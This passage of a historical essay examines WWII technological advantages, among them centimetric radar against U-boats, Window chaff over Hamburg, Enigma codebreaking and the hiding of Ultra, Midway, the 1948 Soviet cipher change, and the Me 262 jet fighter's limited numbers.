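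Metox's replacement, Wanze, radiated far less but also covered only the longer wavelengths. In a log entry of 8 September, quoted in Ghost Bombers, the U-boat command credited Wanze with a sharp fall in attacks. Wanze could not have detected ten-centimetre radar, so something else must have reduced the attacks, possibly a change in when the boats surfaced.

Parts of the German navy had the right answer before or soon after the first patrols, so OP-20-G's statement that the U-boat command became aware of centimetric radar only "by September 1943" is probably too simple. According to Ghost Bombers' *Horchtag*, the head of naval ordnance was reporting on a captured British radio device about three weeks after 2 February. The naval staff suspected new wavelengths from early March, and Bauer's minutes show five Naxos sets with the navy in May. But the navy had no reliable receiver to give the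 boats, and nobody with authority dropped the wrong theories.

Even when Naxos reached the U-boats, its range was so short that it was almost useless. The crew had to take down its fragile aerial by hand before every dive, and the commander of U-625 was lost at sea in January 1944 when this went wrong. A better aerial made Naxos effective in February 1944. The lead over the U-boats lasted about seven months if measured to the first detector, or eleven if measured to a good one.

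The Germans lost 42 U-boats in May 1943, and at the end of the month Admiral Karl Dönitz withdrew the rest from the main North Atlantic convoy routes. Centimetric radar was only part of the reason. Only a few aircraft carried it that spring, and they patrolled the Bay of Biscay, while many of the losses were around the convoys. Escort ships also had ten-centimetre radar, which Valour Canada's *Battle of the Atlantic* calls key to Canadian sinkings from December 1942. The Naval Submarine League lists other Allied additions from the same months: small aircraft carriers sailing with the escorts, bombs thrown ahead of a ship, torpedoes that homed on sound, and Liberator bombers with the range to cover the middle of the ocean. Only 18 of these Liberators operated in the North Atlantic in February. Allied codebreakers were also helping convoys avoid the U-boats.

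All of these factors contributed to the outcome of the Atlantic campaign, and it is hard to say how much each mattered. The radar's clearest separate effect was to let aircraft find U-boats at night, which took away the boats' main protection. In July the head of German naval communications admitted that this "invisibility" was gone.

### Window over Hamburg

A metal strip reflects radio waves most strongly when it is about half a wavelength long. The German Würzburg radar, which aimed guns and guided night fighters, worked at about 54 centimetres, so the best length for a strip was about 27 centimetres. A bundle of these strips drifting slowly down returned an echo like an aircraft's.

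German night defence was unusually vulnerable to Window. Each ground station tracked one bomber and one fighter with Würzburg radar and guided the fighter into position. The fighter then used its own radar, Lichtenstein, to close in. In December 1942 a Wellington crew let a night fighter attack them over Germany so that they could record its radar signals, which showed that Lichtenstein used the same band as Würzburg. Strips of one length would therefore confuse the guns, the ground controllers and the fighters.

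The British Chiefs of Staff approved Window in April 1942 but withdrew approval after Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that German bombers could use the same method against the radar in British night fighters. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, the Germans had already thought of the idea and dropped it for fear that the RAF would take it up.

Meanwhile British bomber losses were rising. In June 1943 Bomber Command lost 5.4 per cent of the aircraft it sent on major raids, and 4.3 per cent on all night operations. At a loss rate of 5 per cent a raid, only about one crew in five would have survived a tour of thirty raids. Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips* quotes Sir Arthur Harris, who led the command, as writing that he had urged the use of Window "at repeated intervals for many months" before the Air Ministry accepted the risk.

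On the night of 24 July nearly 800 bombers attacked Hamburg. An airman quoted by the Scottish Aircrew Association remembered how tiring it was to throw out one bundle of Window a minute. Searchlights swung towards aircraft that did not exist, and the British overheard a German controller saying that the enemy were "reproducing themselves". The RAF lost 12 aircraft, or 1.5 per cent, when it could have expected to lose 6 per cent, according to History Learning Site.

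### How the German defences recovered

German pilots had begun to find bombers by eye before Window appeared. On 3 July single-engined fighters, under a scheme called *Wilde Sau* (Wild Boar), had attacked bombers they could see against fires and searchlights. After Hamburg the Luftwaffe made this a main method and let its radar-equipped crews hunt freely as well. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* describes one such crew over Berlin in August, who saw about twenty bombers in a short time. On 31 August German aircraft also dropped flares above the bombers to light them up.

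That night the RAF lost 47 of 622 aircraft sent to Berlin, or 7.6 per cent. Seventeen of the 47 were Stirlings, which could not fly high enough to be safe. Without the Stirlings, the rate was about 5.8 per cent. On 3 September, when Harris sent only Lancasters and four Mosquitoes, the RAF lost 6.3 per cent. The overall loss rates on both nights were higher than June's average, but Berlin was a longer and more dangerous trip than the Ruhr. Window still confused the guns and the old ground-control system, but it no longer kept losses low by itself.

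A 1950 newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive claims that British losses fell by nearly half for some months and never returned to their old level. The Berlin raids contradict the second claim, at least for individual nights. The RAF also lost 95 of the 795 bombers it sent to Nuremberg in March 1944.

The Germans improved their radar too. The Centre for German Communication and related Technology's *RCM (also known ECM) versus Wurzburg (Würzburg)* reproduces a wartime Allied account that lists at least six modifications of the Würzburg. A new fighter radar, SN-2, used a wavelength of more than three metres, so foil strips cut for Würzburg hardly affected it. German engineers also found that they could detect aircraft by their H2S transmissions. In October 1943 a Naxos receiver on a test tower detected the direction of approaching bombers 180 to 200 kilometres away, and foil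 did not affect it. By July 1944 a senior British signals officer was recommending that crews leave H2S switched off until they were within 40 miles of enemy territory.

### The choice to use or withhold

The decision over a device that its own use will reveal can be written as a sum:

net gain = (gain per month × months until the rival's counter) − cost when the rival uses the device in return

Window is one of the few cases with figures for the first part. In the ten days from 24 July, Bomber Command flew 4,307 night sorties and lost 130 aircraft, or 3.0 per cent of sorties. The number of aircraft Window saved depends on how many would have been lost without it.

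| Assumed loss rate without Window | Expected losses in ten days | Bombers saved in ten days | Saved in a month at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% (all night operations, June) | 185 | 55 | 165 |
| 5.4% (major raids, June) | 233 | 103 | 309 |
| 6% (expected at Hamburg) | 258 | 128 | 384 |

The first line is the fairest, because the 4,307 sorties include minelaying and minor raids. A month is a reasonable estimate of how long the lead lasted at full strength, since the Berlin raids began on 23 August. On that estimate, the gain was about 165 bombers and, with crews of about seven, over 1,100 men. These figures are rough, because the command did not keep up the pace of those ten days and the benefit was probably shrinking throughout.

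Using Window therefore benefited Britain overall if Germany's use of foil did Britain less harm than the loss of about 165 bombers. The harm was almost certainly smaller. German aircraft dropped foil over England from October 1943, but by then the Luftwaffe had too few bombers in the west to gain much from it.

The sum includes only British aircraft. Window also let crews bomb Hamburg with little interference from the guns, and the Government of Canada's figures for German civilians killed by bombing rise from 9,100 in June to 45,000 in July. According to the same history, it is doubtful that bombing cities had yet done lasting harm to German war production. Window was decisive for one week's raids, but there is little sign that it was decisive for anything larger.

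In 1942 nobody in London could have known these numbers. The Chiefs of Staff did not know that Germany already had the idea of Window, so they overestimated the benefit of keeping it secret. Until December they had no firm evidence that the German fighters' radar was vulnerable to it. They could not predict how soon the Luftwaffe would adapt, which it did sooner than it might have because of an experiment that began three weeks before the Hamburg raids. They also had to guess how strong the German bomber force would be a year later.

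Waiting had some merit. A device held back can still be used later, provided the rival does not use it first, and Britain stood to gain more and risk less from using Window as time passed. The raid on Essen in March 1943 carried five times the average tonnage of raids there a year earlier, so each percentage point off the loss rate would save far more aircraft. Meanwhile, the German bomber force was shrinking. A delay into early 1943 is therefore defensible, but the months of delay after that are harder to justify, because losses were climbing and the threat from German bombers was already small.

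The balance of gain and risk looks worse for H2S. Its gain in the spring of 1943 was modest, and using it risked losing the surprise in the Atlantic, where a few hundred good receivers in March would have let the U-boats dive in time again. The RAF took that risk a month before Coastal Command's first centimetric patrol. The German navy's slowness did more than any British precaution to preserve the surprise.

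## Allied codebreaking: an advantage kept by hiding it

From 1941 Britain, later joined by the United States, read much of Germany's most secret radio traffic and called the resulting intelligence Ultra. Unlike foil dropped from a bomber, codebreaking leaves nothing behind for the enemy to find, but acting on the messages can give it away. An enemy whose ships keep meeting hostile aircraft may guess the reason, and could then end the lead by adopting a new cipher. The Allies kept reading the traffic until 1945 by hiding what they were doing and by breaking the ciphers again whenever the Germans changed them.

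### How an Enigma machine enciphered a letter

Enigma, the German forces' main cipher machine, looked like a typewriter with a panel of lamps instead of paper. Pressing a key sent a current through a plugboard, where cables swapped some letters in pairs, and then through three rotors. Each rotor was a wheel with 26 electrical contacts on either side and jumbled wiring between them, so a current that entered at one letter left at another. A reflector sent the current back through the rotors by a different path and through the plugboard again to light the lamp of the enciphered letter. The right-hand rotor moved one place with every keystroke and the others moved less often, so typing the same letter twice usually lit two different lamps.

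The reflector made the machine easy to use. If A became Q at some setting, Q became A, so the receiver could read a message by typing in the cipher text. The reflector also created a weakness, because no letter could be enciphered as itself.

Sender and receiver had to start from identical settings. In the army and air force, they chose three rotors from a set of five and put them in order (60 ways), turned them to a starting position (26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 ways) and joined ten pairs of letters on the plugboard (about 151 trillion ways):

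60 × 17,576 × 150,738,274,937,250 ≈ 159 quintillion

Popular accounts, such as McKay (2020), in *Behind the veil of secrecy*, often cite this figure to show why people thought Enigma unbreakable.

The Germans changed the Enigma settings, usually every day, so that a captured list or a lucky solution would expose only a little traffic. Each network also had its own settings, or key. Harry Hinsley, a historian who had worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, recalled in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993) that the Germans at one time used about fifty Enigma keys, and that the codebreakers had to start again at midnight.

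### How codebreakers recovered the settings

The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring of the German army's rotors in late 1932, helped by lists of settings from a French spy. He then exploited a mistake in German procedure. Operators picked a three-letter starting position for each message and, to guard against errors, enciphered it twice at the beginning. The first and fourth letters of every message therefore stood for the same letter. With enough messages from one day, Rejewski could link such pairs into closed chains. The lengths of these chains depended only on the rotors, so he could ignore the plugboard, which allowed about 100 billion arrangements even though the Germans then joined only six pairs of letters on it. Rejewski and his colleagues made a card index of the chain lengths for all 105,456 rotor settings then possible.

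The Poles repeatedly lost access when the Germans changed Enigma or how they used it. A new reflector made the index useless in 1937. In late 1938, two extra rotors raised the number of rotor orders from 6 to 60, more than the Poles had the equipment to test. In July 1939 they gave their results to Britain and France. In May 1940 the Germans stopped enciphering the starting position twice, and the Polish methods no longer worked.

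By then the British had a method that did not depend on this mistake. They guessed part of a message, such as the opening of a routine weather report, and called the guess a crib. Because Enigma never turned a letter into itself, they could slide the crib along the cipher text and reject any position where a letter lined up with itself. A wrong position has a 25 in 26 chance of passing this test at each letter, so a crib of 20 letters eliminates a little over half of the wrong positions.

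The mathematician Alan Turing designed a machine, the bombe, to find rotor settings that fitted the crib. Suppose the crib implies that A became B at one point in the message, B became C at another, and C became A at a third. The plugboard swaps A with an unknown letter, so the bombe tests a guess, X. For a given rotor setting, the first link then gives B's partner on the plugboard, the second gives C's, and the third gives A's again. If the result is not X, the guess was wrong. If all 26 guesses fail, the bombe rejects the rotor setting and moves on to the next.

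One such loop is a weak test, since a wrong setting will often pass it by chance. On average, a crib with *c* loops leaves 26^(4−*c*) false solutions for each rotor order, which is 26 for three loops and one for four. Plugboard swaps work both ways, and Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician, added a circuit that used this to expose many more contradictions, so the bombe could work with cribs that had fewer loops. The bombe needed to search only about a million rotor settings instead of 159 quintillion combinations.

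### Naval Enigma, won and lost

The German navy used Enigma more carefully than the other services. Its operators chose from eight rotors, which gave 336 possible orders, and disguised the starting positions with secret tables. Erskine (2008) estimates in *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park* that a bombe could test about 50 rotor orders a day, so a single bombe would have taken almost a week to find one key. In June 1941 Bletchley had five bombes and could usually spare only one for the navy's traffic. Turing had invented a statistical method that cut the 336 orders to between 3 and 60, but it required the navy's tables.

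The British therefore set out to capture documents. In April 1940 they took the German vessel Schiff 26, but sailors seem to have looted it before intelligence officers could search it properly. Frank Birch, who headed Bletchley's naval section, later thought this might have delayed the codebreakers by a year. Ian Fleming, then a naval intelligence officer, proposed crash-landing a captured bomber so that its crew could seize a German rescue boat, but nobody carried out the plan. In early 1941 the British captured key lists from the trawler *Krebs*, and in May and June they took two weather ships, using information from Birch's section. On 9 May they boarded the submarine U-110 and took its machine.

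From June 1941 Bletchley could read the key that the Atlantic U-boats used. According to the Naval Submarine League, the delay between a U-boat's transmission and its decryption was 41 hours by September and 26 by October. This was short enough for the Admiralty to steer convoys around the waiting U-boats.

The lead ended on 1 February 1942, when the Atlantic U-boats adopted a machine with a fourth rotor. Bletchley had already worked out the new rotor's wiring, but it lacked cribs because the German navy had replaced its weather code book twelve days earlier. The fourth rotor also multiplied the number of positions by 26. Turing's statistical method would have needed about 7,800 messages a day, far more than the U-boats sent.

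Bletchley could not read the Atlantic key, which it called Shark, for ten and a half months. Its way back in began when Lieutenant Anthony Fasson, Able Seaman Colin Grazier and Tommy Brown, a 16-year-old canteen assistant, boarded the sinking U-559 from a British destroyer in the eastern Mediterranean and retrieved code books. Fasson and Grazier drowned trying to bring out more equipment, almost certainly a four-rotor machine. Erskine points out that Bletchley did not need the machine, although the Admiralty had ordered crews to make every effort to capture one.

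The code books gave Bletchley its cribs again. U-boats encoded their weather reports with a book and then enciphered the result on Enigma. A German shore station rebroadcast the same weather data in a simpler cipher, which Bletchley could read. The codebreakers could then use the captured book to work out the text that the U-boat's operator had typed. For these short reports the boats also set the fourth rotor to a neutral position, which made the machine behave like the older three-rotor Enigma, so existing bombes could attack it. Bletchley broke back into Shark on 13 December 1942.

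This access was also fragile. When the German navy brought in another weather book on 10 March 1943, Bletchley warned the Admiralty that it might be unable to read the traffic for months. It regained access within nine days with a second captured book, which U-boats used to encode convoy sightings, and it solved the cipher for 90 of the 112 days to the end of June. Some solutions came a week or more late, and those for some days of 1943 came only in 1945.

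### Germany was reading the convoys' cipher

During the blackout the Germans had a codebreaking lead of their own. A history released by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, reports that the German navy was reading 35 per cent of traffic in one British naval code by October 1939. Its greatest success was against Naval Cipher No. 3, which the British and American navies shared for convoy messages. By reading these messages, U-boat headquarters could move its patrol lines after a convoy changed course.

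The US Navy's codebreaking unit, OP-20-G, suspected that the Germans were reading Allied convoy messages in February 1943, when three groups of U-boats shifted within half an hour to catch convoy ON 166. It could not prove this until May. OP-20-G's *German Naval Communication Intelligence* describes the proof, a decrypted message telling the U-boats that a convoy had been at 43°57′ north, 48°25′ west on the evening of 6 May, making 9.3 knots. This nearly matched an escort ship's report that evening, sent in Naval Cipher No. 3, which had given 43°56′ north, 48°27′ west and 9.5 knots. The Allies replaced the cipher on 10 June. OP-20-G later confirmed only two more such leaks that year.

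| Period | Bletchley reading the Atlantic U-boats' key | German navy reading Allied convoy messages |
|---|---|---|
| June 1941 to January 1942 | Yes, one to two days late by autumn | Other British naval ciphers, in part |
| February to mid-December 1942 | No | Yes |
| Mid-December 1942 to 10 June 1943 | On most days, with gaps | Yes |
| After 10 June 1943 | On most days, sometimes late | Very little |

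Hinsley said that the German success lasted only until the end of 1942, but the messages of May 1943 show that it lasted longer. Germany had the advantage in the Atlantic for most of 1942, and for the following six months each side was reading the other's messages.

The German navy also had rules for protecting its source. It made only 25 copies of one weekly intelligence bulletin, whose introduction warned that the enemy would change his ciphers if he learned the Germans were reading them. Officers could radio urgent items only in exceptional cases, and had to paraphrase them and leave out the source. But U-boat headquarters sent convoy positions in great detail, in a cipher the Allies were reading. OP-20-G thought the Americans might never have proved the leak if the Germans had followed their rules.

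### What the Allies gave up to hide the source

British officers who received Ultra had to follow strict rules about who could see it and how they could use it. In the Mediterranean, decrypts revealed the sailings of supply ships for the German and Italian armies in North Africa, but commanders could not attack a ship until an aircraft or submarine had seen it. They sent a scout to find the ship as if by accident and radio a sighting report for the enemy to overhear. According to Hinsley, the Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines in the area when it had 25, and a large reconnaissance force on Malta when it had three aeroplanes.

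The British had to stage a sighting of each ship before attacking it, which limited how many they could sink. Hinsley described commanders choosing which five of seventeen ships to attack first. The Soviet Union also received less intelligence than it could have used. Britain sent Moscow summaries of German plans and attributed them to disloyal German officers reporting through Switzerland. It withheld other intelligence because decrypts showed that Germany was reading Soviet ciphers, so anything the Soviets repeated by radio might reach Berlin. Churchill wanted to send more, but the officials responsible for Ultra resisted.

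In the Atlantic, staged sightings could not explain why convoys kept avoiding the U-boats. The British instead used captured pilots and German prisoners' letters to spread stories of a radar that could find submerged submarines from hundreds of miles away. The Allies did have a new airborne radar by 1943, which made the stories easier to believe.

The Allies sometimes used decrypts more openly, as in the summer of 1943, when they attacked U-boats at their refuelling points. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, an NSA study of what Germany knew, reports that German staff noticed that Allied forces had visited every rendezvous in one period of August. After two more losses at an Indian Ocean rendezvous in March 1944, the German navy began to give each U-boat its own settings, which made the codebreakers' work much harder and reduced their access to German messages.

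### Why Germany did not abandon Enigma

The Germans had strong evidence as early as 1939 that Enigma had been broken. After conquering Poland they found decrypted German messages there, and pay records showing that two mathematics students had received exceptionally high salaries. The Polish officers they questioned over the next few years confirmed that Poland had read Enigma, but could not explain how. German experts decided that reading Enigma would have needed a special machine or a huge punched-card operation, and doubted that the Poles had managed either. They corrected the procedure they thought was at fault, used more plugboard cables and kept using the machine.

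The German navy also suspected that its cipher was insecure but did not discover that the Allies had broken it. In September 1941 Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, asked whether the cipher was safe, because convoys were avoiding his patrols. The naval staff replied that a penetration "does not come into question". *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (Mulligan 1985) records that an inquiry that October found no problems. In August 1943 German military intelligence passed on a report from an agent in the US Navy Department that the Allies were reading orders to U-boats as they went out. The navy changed its cipher settings as a precaution but continued to blame radar and treason.

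In *Search for Security*, Ratcliff blames the German navy's investigators, who used flawed methods and would not take obvious signs seriously. The title of Ratcliff's later article, *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure* (2003), points to another cause. Enigma's number of settings, 159 quintillion, is a good measure of its security against an enemy who tries them one by one, but the bombe did not have to. Poor communication between offices also played a part. Meyer thinks the navy apparently never learned of the Polish evidence and the armed forces' cipher office never learned of the agent's report.

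Meyer also shows that the Germans were less complacent than this suggests. In late 1942 the Luftwaffe's signals chief, General Wolfgang Martini, banned operational orders by radio because he thought Enigma only "50 percent secure". By 1944 the army was studying machine attacks on Enigma, and a young naval lieutenant showed that a crib of 50 letters was enough to break a key. German planners sent the orders for the Ardennes offensive of December 1944 by courier. They seem to have suspected enough to limit the damage but not enough to replace Enigma fully, which would have required many thousands of new machines in the middle of a war. They began to order new parts and devices only near the war's end.

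It is uncertain how much the Allied precautions contributed to this. Meyer warns against assuming that the secrecy rules worked just because the codebreaking continued, and he argues that Germany learned the Poles had read Enigma, yet the Allies kept their lead. This is a fair point, though the Germans might well have looked harder if the Allies had attacked after every decrypt without a sighting to explain it. The limits the rules imposed seem sensible, because discovery would have been so damaging and nobody could know how slow the Germans would be to notice.

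### Did Ultra shorten the war by years?

Hinsley, who became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, gave the best-known estimate of Ultra's effect. In 1993 he said it had shortened the war in Europe by "not less than two years and probably by four". According to a memoir published by the British Academy, he was more cautious in private, and thought the war would certainly have lasted one year longer without Ultra, and perhaps two.

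Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, asks what would have happened without Ultra. He rejects the idea that it won the war. Britain survived until June 1941 with little help from it, and he finds no substance in claims that it helped in the Battle of Britain. But he argues that without decrypts the German commander Erwin Rommel would have taken Egypt in the summer of 1942, delaying Allied victory in North Africa from May 1943 to the summer of 1944 at the earliest. U-boats would also have sunk far more shipping. The Normandy landings of June 1944 had little margin for failure even with accurate knowledge of the German divisions, and Hinsley argues that without Ultra they would have had to wait until 1946.

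The early links in this chain are the strongest. U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to June 1941 and 120,000 a month in the rest of the year. Hinsley cites an estimate that Ultra saved about 1.5 million tons. The fall in the monthly rate accounts for only about 970,000 tons over six months, and the rest depends on assuming that the growing U-boat fleet would have sunk more. In one lecture he said the estimate covered six months, and in the other, four. Germany moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean in those months. Hinsley counts this as another effect of Ultra because decrypts had helped to sink so many supply ships there.

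The later steps in Hinsley's argument are much weaker. He set aside whether the Soviet army would have defeated Germany on its own while the western Allies waited, although that army was within fifty miles of Berlin by early 1945. He also left out the atomic bomb, which was ready in the summer of 1945. When a listener asked about it, he agreed that the Allies might well have dropped it on Germany. A Soviet victory or an atomic attack could have ended the war long before 1947, so his estimate of two to four years is probably too high. A delay of several months to a year is more plausible.

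Other historians give intelligence a smaller role. John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of Britain's signals intelligence agency, told the BBC in *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* that Bletchley "is not the war winner that a lot of Brits think it is". Clay Blair argued in *Hitler's U-Boat War* that the U-boats never came close to cutting Britain's supply line. If he is right, Ultra saved many ships and lives in the Atlantic but did not save Britain from defeat.

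Hinsley's account also shows that decrypts were of little use without enough force to act on them. In May 1941 the defenders of Crete had full details of the German plan and still lost the island, though they inflicted heavy losses. At the end of that year German aircraft made the British base on Malta almost useless, and decrypts about supply ships lost their value because the British had little left to attack the ships with. By March 1943 the North Atlantic had too many U-boats for convoys to steer around. Allied escorts and aircraft defeated the U-boats that spring, and Hinsley treats Ultra as one of several causes of that victory. Ultra was probably decisive for the Atlantic campaign of late 1941 and for the defence of Egypt in 1942, but not for the outcome of the war.

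### Midway: decrypts and a single battle

The Battle of Midway in June 1942 is easier to judge, because the decrypts affected a single decision. American codebreakers at Pearl Harbor, led by Joseph Rochefort, could read parts of the Japanese navy's main code. By May they knew that a large force would attack a place the Japanese called AF. Rochefort thought this was Midway, an American-held atoll in the central Pacific, but officers in Washington doubted it. He had the garrison instructed by undersea cable to report by uncoded radio that its water plant had broken down. A Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of water.

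Admiral Chester Nimitz could therefore place his three aircraft carriers north-east of Midway before the Japanese arrived. On 4 June American aircraft fatally damaged all four carriers in the Japanese attacking force, and the Americans eventually lost one of their own. Without the decrypts, Nimitz would probably have had no carriers within reach when the attack began. The decrypts were decisive in that sense, but victory also depended on patrol aircraft finding the Japanese fleet and on American dive-bombers arriving while the defending fighters were busy shooting down torpedo planes.

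Japan had planned to replace its code that spring but did not do so until the last days of May. If it had made the change on time, Nimitz would have known much less. Three days after the main fighting, the *Chicago Tribune* printed a story showing that the US Navy had known the make-up of the Japanese force in advance, but Japan apparently did not notice.

### How the Soviet Union ended an American lead in 1948

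The United States lost a similar lead a few years later. After 1945 its codebreakers, working with the British, read a good deal of Soviet military and police traffic. During 1948 the Soviet Union replaced one cipher system after another, with the last major change coming on a day the Americans called Black Friday. By the end of October the Americans could read almost nothing of importance.

Historians commonly attribute the change to William Weisband, a Russian speaker who worked for the US Army's codebreaking service and had been a Soviet agent since before the war. The FBI identified him in 1950, when a former agent named him as his contact. He served a year in prison for failing to appear before a grand jury, but the government never charged him with espionage, partly because a trial would have exposed its codebreaking. The strongest evidence is a Soviet intelligence memorandum that Alexander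 Vassiliev copied in the KGB's archive in the 1990s. It credits an agent whom historians identify as Weisband with prompting changes that greatly reduced American success.

Germany had decrypts, suspicious losses and an agent's warning, but no source who could tell it which of its ciphers the Allies were reading. Weisband could tell the Soviets which of theirs the Americans were reading, and they did not need to understand the American methods to act on it. The new Soviet ciphers protected only new messages. American codebreakers kept working until 1980 on Soviet telegrams recorded in the 1940s and decrypted about 3,000 of them in whole or in part, some of which helped to expose the atomic spies. They had far less success with current traffic, and North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 caught American intelligence by surprise.

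## Jet aircraft: better machines in too small numbers

Decrypts helped only commanders who had the forces to act on them, and Germany similarly had too few jet fighters in the air. The Messerschmitt 262, or Me 262, was faster than any aircraft the Allies could send against it. German leaders hoped that new weapons such as the Me 262 and the V-2 rocket would turn the war around. German factories delivered more than 1,200 Me 262s, but the Luftwaffe never flew more than 58 jet fighter sorties in a day.

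### What a jet engine gave a fighter

A jet engine compresses air and burns fuel in it, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor before rushing out of the back. The jet's advantage over a piston engine grows with speed. Power is thrust multiplied by speed, so a piston engine of fixed power produces less thrust the faster the aircraft flies, and its propeller also loses efficiency as the tips approach the speed of sound. A jet keeps most of its thrust. The engines on the Me 262's first successful jet flight each gave 1,850 pounds of thrust. If they held that thrust at 530 miles per hour, the pair produced about 5,200 horsepower, roughly three times what the engine of a P-51 Mustang, the main American escort fighter, could produce.

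The Me 262 could reach about 530 miles per hour, compared with about 440 for the Mustang, and its four 30-millimetre cannon could wreck a heavy bomber with a few hits. According to the Warbird Heritage Foundation, the jet was up to 100 miles per hour faster than any fighter in the Fifteenth Air Force, the American bomber force in Italy. When that force attacked Berlin in March 1945, it sent five of its seven fighter groups as escort.

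The speed also left pilots little time to shoot. A pilot attacking a bomber from behind could usefully open fire at about 600 metres and had to turn away at about 200 to avoid a collision, which gave him roughly two seconds. The engines responded slowly to the throttle, so a jet that had slowed to land could not quickly speed up again. The jet could stay in the air for only 60 to 90 minutes.

Britain's jet fighter, the Gloster Meteor, reached its first squadron in July 1944, the same month the first Me 262 unit became operational. Germany never had a monopoly on jet fighters, but its jet was much better. The first Meteors flew at a little over 400 miles per hour, slower than a Mustang, and the RAF used them against V-1 flying bombs over England. The Meteor's engines were far more durable than the Me 262's, though, and ran for about 180 hours between overhauls. The RAF later moved some Meteors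 to the Continent but at first kept them away from German-held territory in case one was captured, and no Meteor ever fought an Me 262.

### How many jets could fight

The aviation historian Alfred Price's *The Messerschmitt 262 Jet Fighter* gives figures for deliveries, aircraft with operational units, and sorties. These can be compared with American records of the Eighth Air Force, which bombed Germany from England. U.S. Air Force historians record that more than 912 heavy bombers attacked on 10 January 1945. Aircrew Remembered gives the size of the force for 31 March, and the American Air Museum's *8th Air Force 938* gives it for 10 April.

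| Date in 1945 | Me 262s delivered so far | With operational units | Jet fighter sorties by day | Eighth Air Force that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Over 500 | About 60 | None | Over 912 bombers |
| 31 March | At least 1,000 | No count | 58 | 1,348 bombers, 889 fighters |
| 10 April | Over 1,000 | About 180 (on 9 April) | 55 | 1,315 bombers, 905 fighters |

On 9 April, German units had 180 jets, 143 of them day fighters. The next day 55 took off to meet the bombers, about one in twenty of the jets Germany had built. The Eighth Air Force sent about 40 aircraft for each jet that took off.

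The 58 sorties of 31 March were the most the jets ever flew in a day. RAF Bomber Command also sent 460 bombers to Hamburg that day, bringing the Allied total to nearly 2,700 aircraft. Price credits the jets with shooting down 14 bombers and two fighters, about 0.6 per cent of that force, for the loss of four jets. His count may be slightly high. It includes seven RAF bombers shot down in one attack. That leaves seven others, but the Eighth Air Force listed only five bombers lost to all causes, though it scrapped four more that came home damaged.

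On 10 April, the jets shot down about one bomber for every four sorties. At that rate, the Luftwaffe would have needed about 375 jet sorties to destroy 5 per cent of the 1,808 bombers, roughly the loss rate that had worried the RAF in 1943. If the same share of jets had flown as on that day, this would have taken nearly 1,000 jets in fighter units. Germany had built that many by then, but it could man and maintain only about a seventh of them as day fighters.

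Some accounts give the jet a better record than this. The Naval History and Heritage Command, a US Navy history office, credits it with destroying 542 Allied aircraft for 100 lost. But 542 is the number German pilots claimed, and pilots on every side overestimated their victories. On 18 March the Germans claimed 12 bombers, but Price could find only eight in the American records.

### Why so few jets flew

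The engine was the first obstacle. The Junkers Jumo 004 needed metals that stayed strong at very high temperatures, but the Allied blockade had left Germany short of the nickel and chromium to make them. An earlier version that used more of these scarce metals had passed several 100-hour tests by 1943, but Germany could not build it in quantity. The production engine's combustion chambers were mild steel thinly coated with aluminium, and they buckled with use. Its turbine blades slowly stretched (creep) until mechanics had to replace the engine.

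Price says the pre-production engines rarely ran for more than ten hours. In June 1944 the nominal life reached 25 hours, and Germany then froze the design so that factories could mass-produce it. Such an engine would last perhaps 17 to 25 flights, and each aircraft needed two engines. By September more than a hundred finished airframes were idle for lack of engines.

Accidents destroyed many of the jets that did reach units. The Me 262 landed at about 100 knots on tyres of synthetic and reclaimed rubber, which often burst. In October 1944, its first full month, the first Me 262 fighter unit, Kommando Nowotny, lost six jets in combat and another seven in accidents or technical failures. *The German Jet Me-262 in 1944* (Bradsher, 2014) reports that the unit began the month with 30 jets and ended it with three fit to fly.

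Pilots were harder to replace than aircraft. Walther Hagenah, an experienced fighter pilot who converted to the Me 262 in early 1945, told Price that his ground school lasted one afternoon and that instructors would not let students look inside the engine because it was secret. Some pilots in his unit had flown about a hundred hours in total. According to Osprey Publishing, a training unit had only three two-seat jets at the end of January 1945, so most students made their first jet flight alone. Bad weather and American raids kept interrupting the courses.

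To get around the shortage, the Luftwaffe retrained bomber pilots, who already knew how to fly on instruments but knew little about air combat. On 9 February one such unit lost six jets and damaged only one American bomber. On 25 February it lost 12 more, including four in an attack on its airfield.

Fuel was also scarce, though this probably limited the jets less than the other fighters, because the jets burned a low-grade fuel that Germany could make from coal. Bradsher reports that cuts in the Luftwaffe's fuel allowance left barely enough for training. Hagenah thought that Germany produced enough fuel and spare engines, but that its transport system was too damaged to deliver them. By April large parts of the piston fighter force could not fly for lack of fuel, which allowed General Adolf Galland to recruit several of its best pilots for his own jet unit.

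Allied fighters could not catch the Me 262 at full speed, but within weeks they were waiting over its airfields, where it had to fly slowly. On 7 October 1944 Kommando Nowotny sent up five jets, its largest effort so far. Lieutenant Urban Drew, circling above in a Mustang, dived on two as they left the runway and shot down both. The Luftwaffe then had to station a whole group of piston-engined fighters and many anti-aircraft guns to protect the jets as they took off and landed. On 10 April 1945 American fighters destroyed 27 of the 55 jets that flew, many of them as they came back short of fuel.

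### Hitler's order for a bomber

People often blame Adolf Hitler for wasting the jet. On 23 May 1944 he learned that none of the Me 262s built so far could carry bombs, and ordered that the aircraft enter service first as a fast bomber. Bradsher concludes that the order delayed its use as a fighter by six months, while Price says it delayed the first fighter unit by less than three weeks.

Bradsher's production figures show that many Me 262s were diverted to bombing. German factories built 72 as bombers and 19 as fighters in September 1944, and 65 bombers and 52 fighters in October. In November and December they built about 225 fighters and no bombers. Yet on 10 January the Luftwaffe still had no jet day fighters in operational units, because the pilots were not ready. This suggests that a lack of fighters was not the main difficulty. Bradsher also draws on Galland's memoirs and an account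 by the designer Willy Messerschmitt. Both men had reasons to blame Hitler, and Galland had lobbied against his order to build the jet as a bomber.

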